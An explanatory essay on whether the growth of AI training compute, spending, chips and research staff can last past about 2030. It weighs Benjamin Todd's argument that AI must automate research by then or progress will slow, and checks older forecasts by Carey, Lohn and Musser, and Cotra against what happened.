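# Limits on the growth of AI training inputs around 2030, and what they would test

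## What goes into training an AI model, and how fast each input has grown

The computing power, money, electricity and data that go into leading AI models have grown several-fold a year, and many analysts think this pace cannot last much beyond 2030. Some of them see the expected slowdown as a test of whether AI systems will take over much of AI research before it happens. If they don't, these analysts expect AI progress to slow sharply.

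An "input slowdown" is a large, lasting drop in an input's growth rate, such as from quadrupling every year to growing by 40% a year. Nobody in this debate argues that the inputs will shrink or even stop growing.

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the network predicts the next word in an enormous body of text, and after each error the training program changes the numbers slightly so that the error would have been smaller. In the second, post-training, developers train the network further on example answers and on problems whose solutions a program can check. This teaches it to follow instructions, write code or reason at length.

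Both stages consist almost entirely of arithmetic, so researchers measure a training run by counting operations. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and training compute is the total FLOP used to train one model. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2×10^25 FLOP (a 2 followed by 25 zeros).

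Models improve through better algorithms as well as more compute. Algorithmic progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, which Epoch AI estimates at a factor of 3 a year, with a range from 2 to 6. At the central estimate, a result that took 3×10^25 FLOP last year takes 10^25 this year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. If training compute grows by a factor of 4 a year and algorithms improve by a factor of 3, effective compute grows by a factor of 12. The uncertainty about algorithms alone gives a range from 8 to 24.

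These all measure inputs. A common measure of what the trained model can do is its time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

### The growth of training compute

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026. That means it has doubled about every five months. Among the five largest models at any given time, training compute has grown roughly 10,000-fold since 2020.

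The more usual figure, "4 to 5 times a year", comes from a 2024 analysis by Epoch AI. The training compute of notable models of all kinds grew 4.1 times a year between 2010 and May 2024. For models that were among the ten largest when released, it grew 5.3 times a year over the same period, though growth seems to have been faster at first and about 4.2 times a year after 2018. That later rate excludes two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, and including them lowers it to 3.3. Compute for language models grew more than 9 times a year from 2017, but only because they started small. Once the largest language models caught up with the rest of the field around 2020, their growth also slowed to about 5 times a year.

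The growth of training compute has slowed once before. The institute's tentative explanation is that early experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so researchers could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters of chips.

As a check, the same analysis projected growth of 4 times a year forward from GPT-3, which was trained with 3×10^23 FLOP in 2020. The projection gives 10^25 FLOP for the largest model of March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and 4×10^25 for December 2023, when Google's Gemini Ultra came out. The estimates for those two models are 2×10^25 and 5×10^25. That is a good fit for a trend line, though the check covers less than four years.

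### Two ways to split the growth

The compute of a training run is the number of chips, times the operations each chip performs per second, times the length of the run. Strictly there is a fourth term, the fraction of their top speed that the chips reach in practice, but it has improved only about 1.1 times a year in the few models with data. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each of the three main factors, for frontier models since 2018:

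| Factor | Growth per year (median) | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17× | 3.74–4.62× |

The three medians multiply to about 3.6, less than the directly measured 4.17, because the dataset is missing different figures for different models. For the models with all three figures on record, the product grew by a factor of 4.27 a year, which is close to the direct measurement. On a logarithmic scale, additional chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for about a third and faster chips for the rest.

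Growth in training compute can also be split into growth in spending and growth in the computing power each dollar buys. According to Epoch AI, training costs grow by a factor of about 3.5 a year, and the computing power per dollar of AI chips has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Together these give a factor of 5.2, near the observed 5, although the two figures cover different periods. Computing power per dollar rises in jumps. It stayed almost flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put its growth at a factor of 1.35 a year, so 1.4 is a reasonable long-run figure. Using that figure, spending accounts for nearly four-fifths of the growth in training compute on a logarithmic scale.

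The parts of the two splits don't match one to one. More chips and longer runs both count as spending, since a laboratory that rents its chips pays by the chip-hour. Faster chips improve price-performance only to the extent that their speed rises faster than their price.

### Which factors run out

A training run could physically last three years, but starting later lets a laboratory use better chips and algorithms. Suppose a laboratory wants a finished model by a fixed date and must choose its chips and algorithms when the run begins. Starting T years before that date gives it T years of computing, but on technology that is T years old by the end. If chips and algorithms together improve by a factor of r each year, the run's effective compute is proportional to T divided by r^T, which is largest when T = 1/ln(r). With algorithms improving by a factor of 3 a year and hardware by a factor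 of 1.35, r is 4.05 and the best run length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

This simple version of the argument reproduces the median that Epoch AI reports, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and at that rate it will reach the limit around May 2027 (interval August 2025 to September 2029). Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* instead allows runs of up to a year and puts the date at March 2029. It gives two conflicting ranges for that date, February 2028 to November 2030 and 2026 to 2036. The wider range seems safer because only 19 models had the necessary data. In the same calculation, training compute has grown 4.8 times a year, but would have grown only 3.2 times a year if every run had lasted exactly one year. Developers could make up the difference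 by adding chips faster or by spreading a run over several data centres.

The limit on training duration would also loosen if the progress it is supposed to constrain slowed down. If algorithmic progress fell from a factor of 3 a year to a factor of 2, the same formula would give a best training length of about 12 months.

The number of chips in the world also limits how many a laboratory can add. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI had been quadrupling its compute each year while the world total tripled. If both companies kept outgrowing the world total at that rate, starting from a joint share of 20%, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they could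 grow only as fast as the chip industry.

Spending is also limited, though less tightly. Investment in AI chips and data centres was heading for about $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, by the same estimate. If it doubled every year from there, it would exceed the output of the whole world economy in under seven years. Growth in spending has to slow well before then, unless AI makes the economy grow far faster than it ever has.

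Price-performance is the factor that can keep growing, because it comes from better chip design and manufacturing and doesn't require a larger share of any resource. Epoch AI expects chips to keep improving even if investment stops growing. The stock of chips would also keep growing for some years, because each year's purchases add to the existing stock.

If only this factor remained, compute would grow 1.4 times a year instead of 4. Over five years, it would grow about 5-fold (1.4^5 = 5.4) instead of about 1,000-fold (4^5 = 1,024), and 1,000-fold growth would take more than twenty years. As a forecast, this overstates the slowdown a little, since spending would presumably keep rising with the economy. It also leaves out algorithms. If these kept improving 3 times a year, effective compute would still grow about 4 times a year instead of 12, but it is disputed whether algorithmic progress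 can keep up that pace without fast-growing compute.

### The final run and the rest of a laboratory's compute

The growth rates for training compute cover only the final training run, which produces the model a company releases. Most of a laboratory's computing goes to other work. Before the final run, researchers test ideas at smaller scale, generate artificial training data and train models they never release. Afterwards, the company needs chips to run the model for its users, which is called inference.

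Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D), including final training runs, and $1.8 billion on inference. The figures come from press reports on documents that OpenAI showed investors that September, so they include a projection for the last quarter. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending. The shares were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that had to publish accounts because of their stock-market listings. These results cover only three companies and measure spending rather than FLOP. The final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher, because chips stand idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

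A laboratory that uses a low share of its chips for final training runs can enlarge those runs for a while without buying more chips, by taking them from experiments. But this gain comes only once. Raising the share from 10% to 100%, which would end all experiments, would allow final runs 10 times larger. At a growth rate of 4 times a year, final runs would reach that size in about 20 months.

OpenAI's total compute has meanwhile grown fast. The company has disclosed that the data centres it uses had 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Allowing for better chips, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts this into a 17-fold increase in computing capacity over the two years, to the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. R&D took more than half of OpenAI's compute in 2024 and roughly half in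 2025, when inference took the rest, so the compute available for making new models grew more slowly than the total.

Compute for the final training run can fall while total R&D compute rises. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that until 2025 each full generation of GPT models used about 100 times the compute of the one before, and that on this pattern GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training. Instead GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute still rose that year from about $5 billion to about $9 billion.

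Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in post-training. Developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, new post-training methods produced "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering, and these methods could match the old performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, and it was quicker to apply the new methods intensively to a smaller model than to make them work on one the size of GPT-4.5. The saving could not last, because post-training compute was growing too fast. One estimate is that it grows tenfold every four months, a rate that would take it from a hundredth of pre-training compute to the same amount in eight months. The paper therefore forecast that GPT-6 would return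 to larger training runs.

That forecast is hard to check because no estimate of similar quality exists for the training compute of closed models from 2026, whose developers don't disclose the details. For earlier closed models, Epoch AI often inferred compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute. It did not apply the method to reasoning models, whose scores also depend on how much compute they use while answering. The largest training run Epoch AI lists as known is still that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, at about 5×10^26 FLOP.

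The trend of 5 times a year also describes the largest models, which are not always the best ones. Epoch AI notes that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than 3 times its training compute. A series of modest final training runs would therefore be weak evidence that growth in inputs had slowed, if the laboratories' total compute kept multiplying.

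## The argument that AI automates research by about 2030 or slows down

If compute, money and staff can't keep multiplying, either AI progress slows or something else has to drive it. Benjamin Todd makes this argument most fully in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. He published it in March 2025 as *The case for AGI by 2030* and updated it in October 2026. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people. Todd expects the decisive years to be roughly 2028 to 2032: "Either progress slows, or AI itself overcomes these bottlenecks".

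The argument depends more on AI that can do AI research than on AGI. In the first version of the article, Todd wrote that he most wanted to forecast this kind of AI, and that AI able to do almost all remote work more cheaply than people might take longer. Below, the "automation outcome" means that AI does enough AI research to sustain or speed up progress after growth in the inputs slows. The "slow-growth outcome" means that progress slows to the pace that better chips and ordinary growth in spending and staff allow.

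The idea appeared before Todd's article in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), which has a section in its first chapter headed "It's this decade or bust". Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, measures progress in orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases, of effective compute. He estimated that compute and algorithms each contributed about half an order of magnitude a year, or about a factor of 10 a year together. He added a third source of gains, "unhobbling", which meant turning a chatbot into an agent, a system that carries out a long series of steps towards a goal. He thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" if these trends held.

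The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also used the phrase "this decade or bust" in 2025, but he was much less confident that AGI would arrive this decade. AI systems don't keep learning on the job as a new employee does, and he thought this could hold them back for some time. The 80,000 Hours article lists his essay among the best cases against transformative AI in the next few years. The three writers agree that the present growth is temporary but disagree about how far it will take AI. Aschenbrenner expected AGI well before the end of the decade, Patel doubted it, and Todd originally put the odds at about even.

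Todd doesn't number his premises, but the argument has four steps:

1. The inputs to AI progress can't keep growing at their present rates much past 2028–2032.
2. The pace of AI progress depends on how fast those inputs grow.
3. AI that can do AI research could make up for slower growth in the inputs.
4. So the yearly chance of building such AI is highest up to about 2030, and falls after that if nobody has built it by then.

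### The limit on research staff

The AI industry can't keep growing faster than the supply of its inputs. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, pointed out in January 2026 that the industry has expanded by taking chips, electricity and technical staff from other uses. If it kept growing at current rates, it would use a huge fraction of all three by 2032. Todd expects chip production and electricity to start slowing the growth of compute after 2028, and thinks money will limit it less as long as AI revenue keeps rising.

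He argues that because each discovery makes the next one harder to find, steady algorithmic progress requires an exponentially growing number of researchers. The field's workforce has grown exponentially so far. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind more than tripled in the same period. The number of machine-learning papers has doubled about every two years.

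OpenAI's workforce has been doubling about every 14 months. If that continued, the company would have 30,000 employees in 2029 and 300,000 in 2033, while its competitors tried to hire from the same pool. But these figures count all employees, including salespeople. Todd admits that it is hard to say who is advancing AI capabilities, and he assumes this group needs to double every one to three years, which would be a 10-fold to 1,000-fold increase over a decade. He also doesn't estimate how many people could do the work.

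I would therefore treat his date for this limit as a judgement call.

He expects the research workforce to keep growing easily until the end of the decade, then more slowly in the early 2030s unless AI can substitute for researchers by then. Staff would therefore become a limit later than chips.

### Why progress depends on growing inputs

More compute improves models directly. Researchers also use it to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so Todd expects algorithmic progress to slow as growth in compute slows.

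Some recent gains also came from one-time shifts, such as the rapid growth of post-training from a small share of compute. According to 80,000 Hours, reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which models practise on problems, now takes most training compute, so that shift is largely over.

The time that models spend working on an answer may be a similar case. Wiblin explained in a January 80,000 Hours episode that developers could go from no thinking time to about a minute, but that the world doesn't have enough chips to give ordinary questions 10 or 100 minutes. He drew on work by the philosopher Toby Ord, and attributed more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models to longer thinking. That share now looks too high. In a February update to the episode, he passed on a reply from Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls 5 to 10 times a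 year. By July, he had concluded in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that longer thinking mattered less than people had believed.

The coding agents of late 2025 are better evidence that progress follows inputs. Many commentators had expected agents to stay unreliable until researchers solved continual learning or some other basic problem. Wiblin saw no progress on any of them, yet within a few months programmers were handing whole projects to agents. The best explanation he has found is that developers applied more data, more compute and more reinforcement learning. He is inferring this from outside the companies, which keep most details of their training secret.

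### What could replace the missing growth

Todd describes a race in which AI has to earn enough to pay for its next round of training before that round becomes unaffordable, and has to start contributing to research before the supply of human researchers runs out.

For the second part, Todd suggested a threshold in the first version of his article. Once AI tools make researchers more than twice as productive as those without them, the effect is like doubling the research workforce. He thought this might be enough to start a feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. But he also estimated that a single doubling replaces only one to three years of staff growth, so productivity would have to keep doubling every one to three years just to keep progress steady. Wiblin similarly argues that even if AI writes nearly all of a laboratory's code, that may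 only offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

Todd's case that AI could automate research by about 2030 rests largely on time horizons, the length of tasks that models can complete at a given reliability. In September 2026, leading models could complete tasks of about three hours with 80% reliability, on a set of software, security and AI research tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would reach a working month (167 hours) in the second half of 2028, after nearly six doublings, and a working year (2,000 hours) in late 2029, after a little over nine. These dates match Todd's own extrapolation of month-long tasks in 2028 and multi-year tasks a year or two later.

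That leaves little time before the inputs slow. If the doubling time went back to seven months, as it was before 2024, month-long tasks would arrive in early 2030 and year-long tasks in early 2032, at the end of Todd's window.

METR's tasks also have clear goals, while much research doesn't, and Todd thinks the best case against his own view starts from this difference. AI might become superhuman at well-defined tasks but stay poor at long, vague ones that need a lot of background knowledge, because nobody can check the results quickly enough to train on them. An engineer who spends half the working day coding and codes ten times faster with AI gets less than twice as much done overall. People would remain the bottleneck, AI revenue would level off once the well-defined tasks were automated, and investors would have less reason to pay for larger training runs.

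### The falling yearly chance

The fourth step converts growth rates into probabilities. Nobody knows how much effective compute it takes to build AI that can do AI research. A simple model of this uncertainty gives every tenfold increase the same chance, p, of being enough if the earlier ones weren't. If effective compute grows by a factor of g in a year, that year covers log₁₀(g) tenfold increases, and the chance of success during the year is 1 − (1 − p)^log₁₀(g).

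The table uses p = 5% only as an illustration. The last column shows how long it would take to make the amount of progress that takes 2.5 years at today's rate.

| Compute, growth per year | Algorithms, growth per year | Effective compute, growth per year | Chance of success per year | Time for 2.5 years' progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 12× | 5.4% | 2.5 years |
| 1.5× | 3× | 4.5× | 3.3% | 4.1 years |
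| 1.5× | 1.5× | 2.25× | 1.8% | 7.7 years |
| 1.5× | none | 1.5× | 0.9% | 15.3 years |

When compute and algorithms each improve by only 1.5 times a year, the yearly chance drops to about a third. That ratio hardly depends on p. If p were 20% rather than 5%, the yearly chance would fall from about 21% to about 8%. Effective compute that grows 12 times a year increases about 20,000-fold in four years. At 2.25 times a year, the same increase takes about 12 years.

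With a constant p, the yearly chance stays level while inputs grow fast and then drops, so it doesn't peak around 2030. It would rise towards 2030 only if p rose as AI came closer to doing research, but then the later drop would also be smaller. If p has tripled to 15% by the time effective compute is growing 2.25-fold a year, the yearly chance is 5.6%, slightly higher than before the slowdown. Someone who thinks AI will be close to automating research in 2030 should therefore expect a slowdown to delay automation by some years. The odds fall steeply mainly if AI is still far from automating research or the distance is unknown.

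Todd wrote in the 2025 version of his article that a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take over 14 years instead of 2.5 if compute and algorithmic efficiency grew by 50% a year instead of tripling. His figure fits 50% annual growth in effective compute as a whole. Tripling both for 2.5 years multiplies effective compute by 243 (9^2.5), and matching that at 50% a year would take 13.5 years, or 15.3 if compute quadruples at the start, as in the table. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow by 50% a year, which is the more natural reading of his sentence, the leap takes about 7 years.

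The October 2026 update of the 80,000 Hours article drops the claim. It now estimates that two years' progress would take 3 to 5 years if compute growth slowed to about 50% a year, and 5 to 7 if growth of the research workforce also slowed dramatically. These figures fit the arithmetic better. Two years of growth at 12 times a year is a 144-fold increase, which takes 3.3 years at 4.5 times a year and 6.1 years at 2.25 times.

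### Whether there are only two outcomes

In 2025 Todd put the odds of the two outcomes at roughly 50:50, though he said his estimate could vary between 30% and 80% depending on the day. He also allowed for mixed outcomes. Growth in inputs might slow gradually, or a conflict over Taiwan, where most of the leading AI chips are made, might cause a delay of several years and push AGI into the early 2030s. He kept the two-way split because he thought a simple model was a useful place to start.

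That leaves him open to the objection that this is a false choice. Growth in inputs could slow so gradually that no single period is decisive, a new method could sustain progress without more inputs or automated research, or the breakthrough could come late.

Todd accepts the point about gradual slowing and doesn't expect progress to halt suddenly. He claims only that the yearly chance of a breakthrough falls substantially if one hasn't come by 2028–2032. A gradual slowdown would spread that fall over more years, as in the middle rows of the table.

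New methods are a harder problem for Todd's argument, because they have kept the trend going before. Reasoning models took off in 2024, just as many people thought that progress from larger pre-training runs was fading. Todd counts a new driver like this every one or two years, and a more fundamental advance about once a decade. He replies that researchers find new methods because compute and talent keep growing, so slower growth in these inputs would mean fewer discoveries. This is plausible, but nearly all his examples come from years of fast growth, so they can't show what happens without it. Deep learning, the approach behind all these models, is a mixed case. By his account, its main ideas date from the 1970s and 1980s, long before the boom, but they succeeded only once researchers had massive amounts of data and compute.

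The late breakthrough now has a place in his forecast. In the October 2026 update he replaced the two outcomes with three scenarios, assuming no major pause in AI development:

- **Fast, 40%:** AI with transformative effects arrives within the next few years.
- **Medium, 30%:** It hasn't arrived by 2029 and progress starts to slow, but AI is close enough that it still arrives before 2036.
- **Everything else, 30%:** This includes a long scenario in which AI automates many well-defined tasks and the world otherwise looks fairly normal for decades.

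Todd thinks each probability could easily move by 25 percentage points, so the drop from 50% to 40% for the fast scenario means little. The medium scenario matters more, because it assigns a 30% chance to something other than automation by 2030 or a long slowdown. He also puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50%.

Wiblin had already described the period after 2032 in similar terms. In the January 80,000 Hours episode, he called 2028 to 2032 a possible "make-or-break period". If AGI didn't arrive in that window, he thought it would almost certainly still come after "a slower grind", with progress depending on more chip factories and better chips. He would have been shocked to see AI research fully automated in 2027, but thought this began to look plausible around 2029 or 2030. A month later, he noted that many experts had suddenly shortened their forecasts, and suspected their mood had changed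 more than the technology had. In his July recording, he still warned that programming is only one part of AI research and that the messier parts could lag behind it by many years.

One of Todd's forecasts shows how hard it is to tell which will come first. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. According to the updated 80,000 Hours article, AI had saturated FrontierMath by September 2026. Mathematics suits current training methods unusually well because answers are easy to check, but the forecast was off by about four years, which is as long as the window from 2028 to 2032.

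## Early forecasts that compute growth was about to end

Analysts were predicting an end to the rapid growth of training compute years before 2030 became the date usually given. Enough time has passed to check their forecasts from 2018 and 2022.

Those forecasts started from the same trend, reported in OpenAI's blog post *AI and compute* (2018). The post estimated that compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than tenfold growth a year. The series ran from AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from late 2017 that used 300,000 times as much compute. Between 1959 and 2012, compute had doubled about every two years, a pace that would have given a sevenfold increase between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero.

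OpenAI thought the trend could last "several more years". The hardware for the largest runs cost less than $10 million, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on computer hardware, so spending could grow a lot before cost became the limit. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the company expected another five years of this growth from existing hardware technology.

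### Extending the trend until the money runs out

In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) asked how soon such growth would become unaffordable. His method uses the cost of the largest run today, the rate at which that cost grows, and the most anyone would pay for a run.

He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. He assumed that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.5 months, or grew tenfold in just under a year. That doubling time came from OpenAI's original text, according to AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*. The price of computation was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest run rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

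Carey assumed that a government would spend at most 1% of US GDP, or $200 billion, because the United States had spent about that share on the Manhattan Project. The trend would reach that amount in five to six years, in 2023 or 2024. He assumed a limit of $20 billion for a private company, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, which the trend would reach in 3.5 to 4.5 years. Specialised chips that made computing another 1,000 times cheaper would add only three or four years, so he concluded that the trend had to end within 3.5 to 10 years, by 2028 at the latest. In his footnotes, he mistakenly used the number of years per tenfold increase as the number of tenfold increases per year. Correcting this makes the government and company dates three to six months earlier.

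Three and a half years later, Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, did a similar calculation for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. They measured compute in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is what a machine performing 10^15 operations a second does in a day, or 8.64×10^19 FLOP. Their calculation goes like this:

1. A Google TPU v3, a processor built for AI, took about 57 hours to perform one petaFLOPS-day at its top advertised speed. Renting it for that long cost about $450.
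2. GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaFLOPS-days to train, which comes to around $1.65 million at this price. The true cost was probably closer to $4.6 million, since chips never run at full speed, but Lohn and Musser kept their assumptions low so as not to exaggerate the problem.
3. On their version of the 3.4-month trend, the largest model at the end of 2021 would need just over a million petaFLOPS-days. That would cost over $450 million.
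4. From there the cost doubles every 3.4 months, so it reaches a budget B after 3.4 × log₂(B / $450 million) months.

A single training run would therefore cost as much as the National Ignition Facility ($3.5 billion) by October 2022 and as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023. In October 2024 it would pass the cost of one year of the Apollo program, scaled to the same share of GDP (about $450 billion). By June 2026 it would cost as much as the entire US GDP, which would be about $26 trillion if it grew 3% a year from its 2019 level. That is 58,000 times the starting cost, or nearly 16 doublings, which would take 54 months.

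Cheaper computing hardly changes the projected date. If computing power per dollar doubled every four years, the cost of training would pass US GDP in November 2026, and if it doubled every two years, in May 2027. Chip supply gave a similar date. Lohn and Musser estimated that data centres received 35 million AI chips a year and used each for three years. If the trend continued, one model would need every one of those chips for three years by December 2025. A tenfold error in the chip count would move that date by only a year.

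They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and might have broken already. They expected progress to continue, but to come from better algorithms and more specialised applications rather than ever larger training runs. So they advised governments to focus more on attracting and training researchers and less on outspending rivals on compute.

### Cotra's ceiling on spending

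Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, also used a budget limit in her 2020 "biological anchors" report, but to forecast when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. Her estimates of the compute required, based mostly on comparisons with the human brain, ranged over many orders of magnitude. For each year, she calculated the chance that the compute a developer could afford would be enough.

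Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that this cost would then double about every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. She assumed that GDP would grow 3% a year. She derived the 1% ceiling by supposing that a government might spend 1% of GDP a year for five years on a training project, and that the project would cost five times as much as its final run. With these numbers, spending reaches the ceiling in the early 2040s.

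After that, only better chips, better algorithms and economic growth add to effective compute. Cotra assumed that computing power per dollar doubles every 2.5 years and that the compute needed for a given result halves every two to three years. Under these assumptions, effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year before the ceiling and 1.8 a year after it, which is a slowdown of about a third on a logarithmic scale.

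Cotra's probabilities flatten by a similar amount. According to Scott Alexander's summary in *Biological Anchors*, she gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. If it hasn't yet arrived, the average chance per year is about 2.8% between 2031 and 2052 and about 1.9% from then until 2100. The ceiling can't explain all of that fall, because she also assumed that chips and algorithms would eventually stop improving. The fall is still much gentler than in Todd's argument, mainly because she expected spending to grow slowly in the first place.

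Training costs have actually grown about 3.5 times a year. At that rate, if a run cost $1 billion in 2025, one would cost 1% of US GDP by about 2029 or 2030, more than a decade before Cotra projected reaching that ceiling. In 2022, she moved her median forecast to 2040. In a later review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander judges a date in the 2050s no longer plausible but credits her with foreseeing the AI boom.

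### How the forecasts turned out

Carey, Lohn and Musser were right that compute growth of more than 10 times a year could not last. Growth at that rate had stopped before Lohn and Musser wrote. Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute used in the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Staying on the trend would have required a model trained with roughly 100 times GPT-3's compute, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

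Lohn and Musser noticed that GPT-3 fell below their trendline and took this as a sign that a slowdown might have begun. But they also wrote that compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, more or less uninterrupted, up to GPT-3. This does not match their own figures, in which GPT-3 used about 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet had eight years earlier, a doubling every five months.

The gap widened afterwards. The table extends their trendline to the release dates of two later models and compares it with the estimates of what those models used:

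| Model | Estimated training compute | Compute on the 2022 trendline | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3×10^23 FLOP | 1.7×10^24 FLOP | about 5-fold |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2×10^25 FLOP | 1.7×10^27 FLOP | about 80-fold |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5×10^26 FLOP | 5×10^29 FLOP | about 1,000-fold |

Brockman's prediction was the least accurate. Five years of the trend would have multiplied compute by about 200,000, but GPT-4 used only about 120 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

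But compute kept growing, doubling about every five and a half months from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Lohn and Musser had suggested that GPT-4 was slow to arrive because OpenAI had turned from bigger models to products built on GPT-3, such as the programming tool Codex. GPT-4 came out 14 months after their report. Although they misjudged whether anyone would build it soon, they estimated its training compute quite well. They calculated that a GPT-4 with 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3 would need at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days, or 4×10^25 FLOP, which is about twice the current estimate for the real model.

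### Why the starting trend was too steep

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that compute for leading models doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2022, and about every seven months for the largest models (CNAS 2024). Doubling every six months quadruples compute each year.

Part of the difference comes from the choice of models. OpenAI selected well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail for an estimate. It listed some important results with modest compute separately and left them out of the trend. One was the original 2017 transformer, which introduced the design behind today's language models and took about a 20,000th of AlphaGo Zero's compute to train. The later estimates also cover more years, including the flat period after AlphaGo Zero, so selection can't account for the whole difference.

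These forecasts depend far more on the growth rate than on anything else. If compute doubles every 3.4 months, a tenfold larger budget buys only 11 more months of growth, so Lohn and Musser had little reason to worry about errors in prices and chip counts. Training costs grew more slowly. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* estimates that they rose by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year between 2009 and 2022, or roughly threefold a year, and CNAS puts the doubling time for the largest models at 10 months. At these rates, a tenfold larger budget buys two to three more years.

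At these rates, Carey's calculation has the cost of the largest training run growing from $10 million in 2018 to $200 billion between 2027 and 2030, instead of in 2023 or 2024. If the calculation starts from GPT-3's probable cost of $4.6 million in 2020, the cost reaches $200 billion between late 2029 and 2033.

Lennart Heim, who led work on compute at the Centre for the Governance of AI, warned in 2023 that the hardware for one training run could in theory cost more than US GDP around the mid-2030s, according to Fortune (2024). Lohn and Musser had put that point in 2026. This history is a reason to distrust exact dates around 2030, though today's analysts have a better-measured trend to start from. The trend is also slower now, so a mistake about how much companies will pay shifts the date further, by years.

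### Capabilities during the supposed slowdown

AI did not visibly stagnate when compute grew more slowly than OpenAI's trend. GPT-3 appeared in the middle of the flat period Lyzhov described, and ChatGPT, GPT-4, reasoning models and coding agents followed.

The flat period is weak evidence that AI progress doesn't need fast-growing compute. During that period, the record for the largest training run passed from AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program, to a language model. Language models' own training compute was growing fast throughout those years as they caught up with AlphaGo Zero. Its growth since then has been slow only by comparison with the 2018 trend.

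An early post from AI Impacts also warned against the opposite mistake of reading OpenAI's data as a sign that dramatically more capable systems were coming soon. It pointed to the pharmaceutical industry, where research spending has risen exponentially while the development of new drugs has only held steady. Rapid growth in AI compute might likewise have been needed just to maintain an ordinary rate of progress.

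If so, slower compute growth would hold back AI progress, but how much can't be estimated from the years since 2018, because language models have never gone through a long slowdown like the one analysts now expect around 2030.

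## Power, chips and communication delays: what is physically possible by 2030

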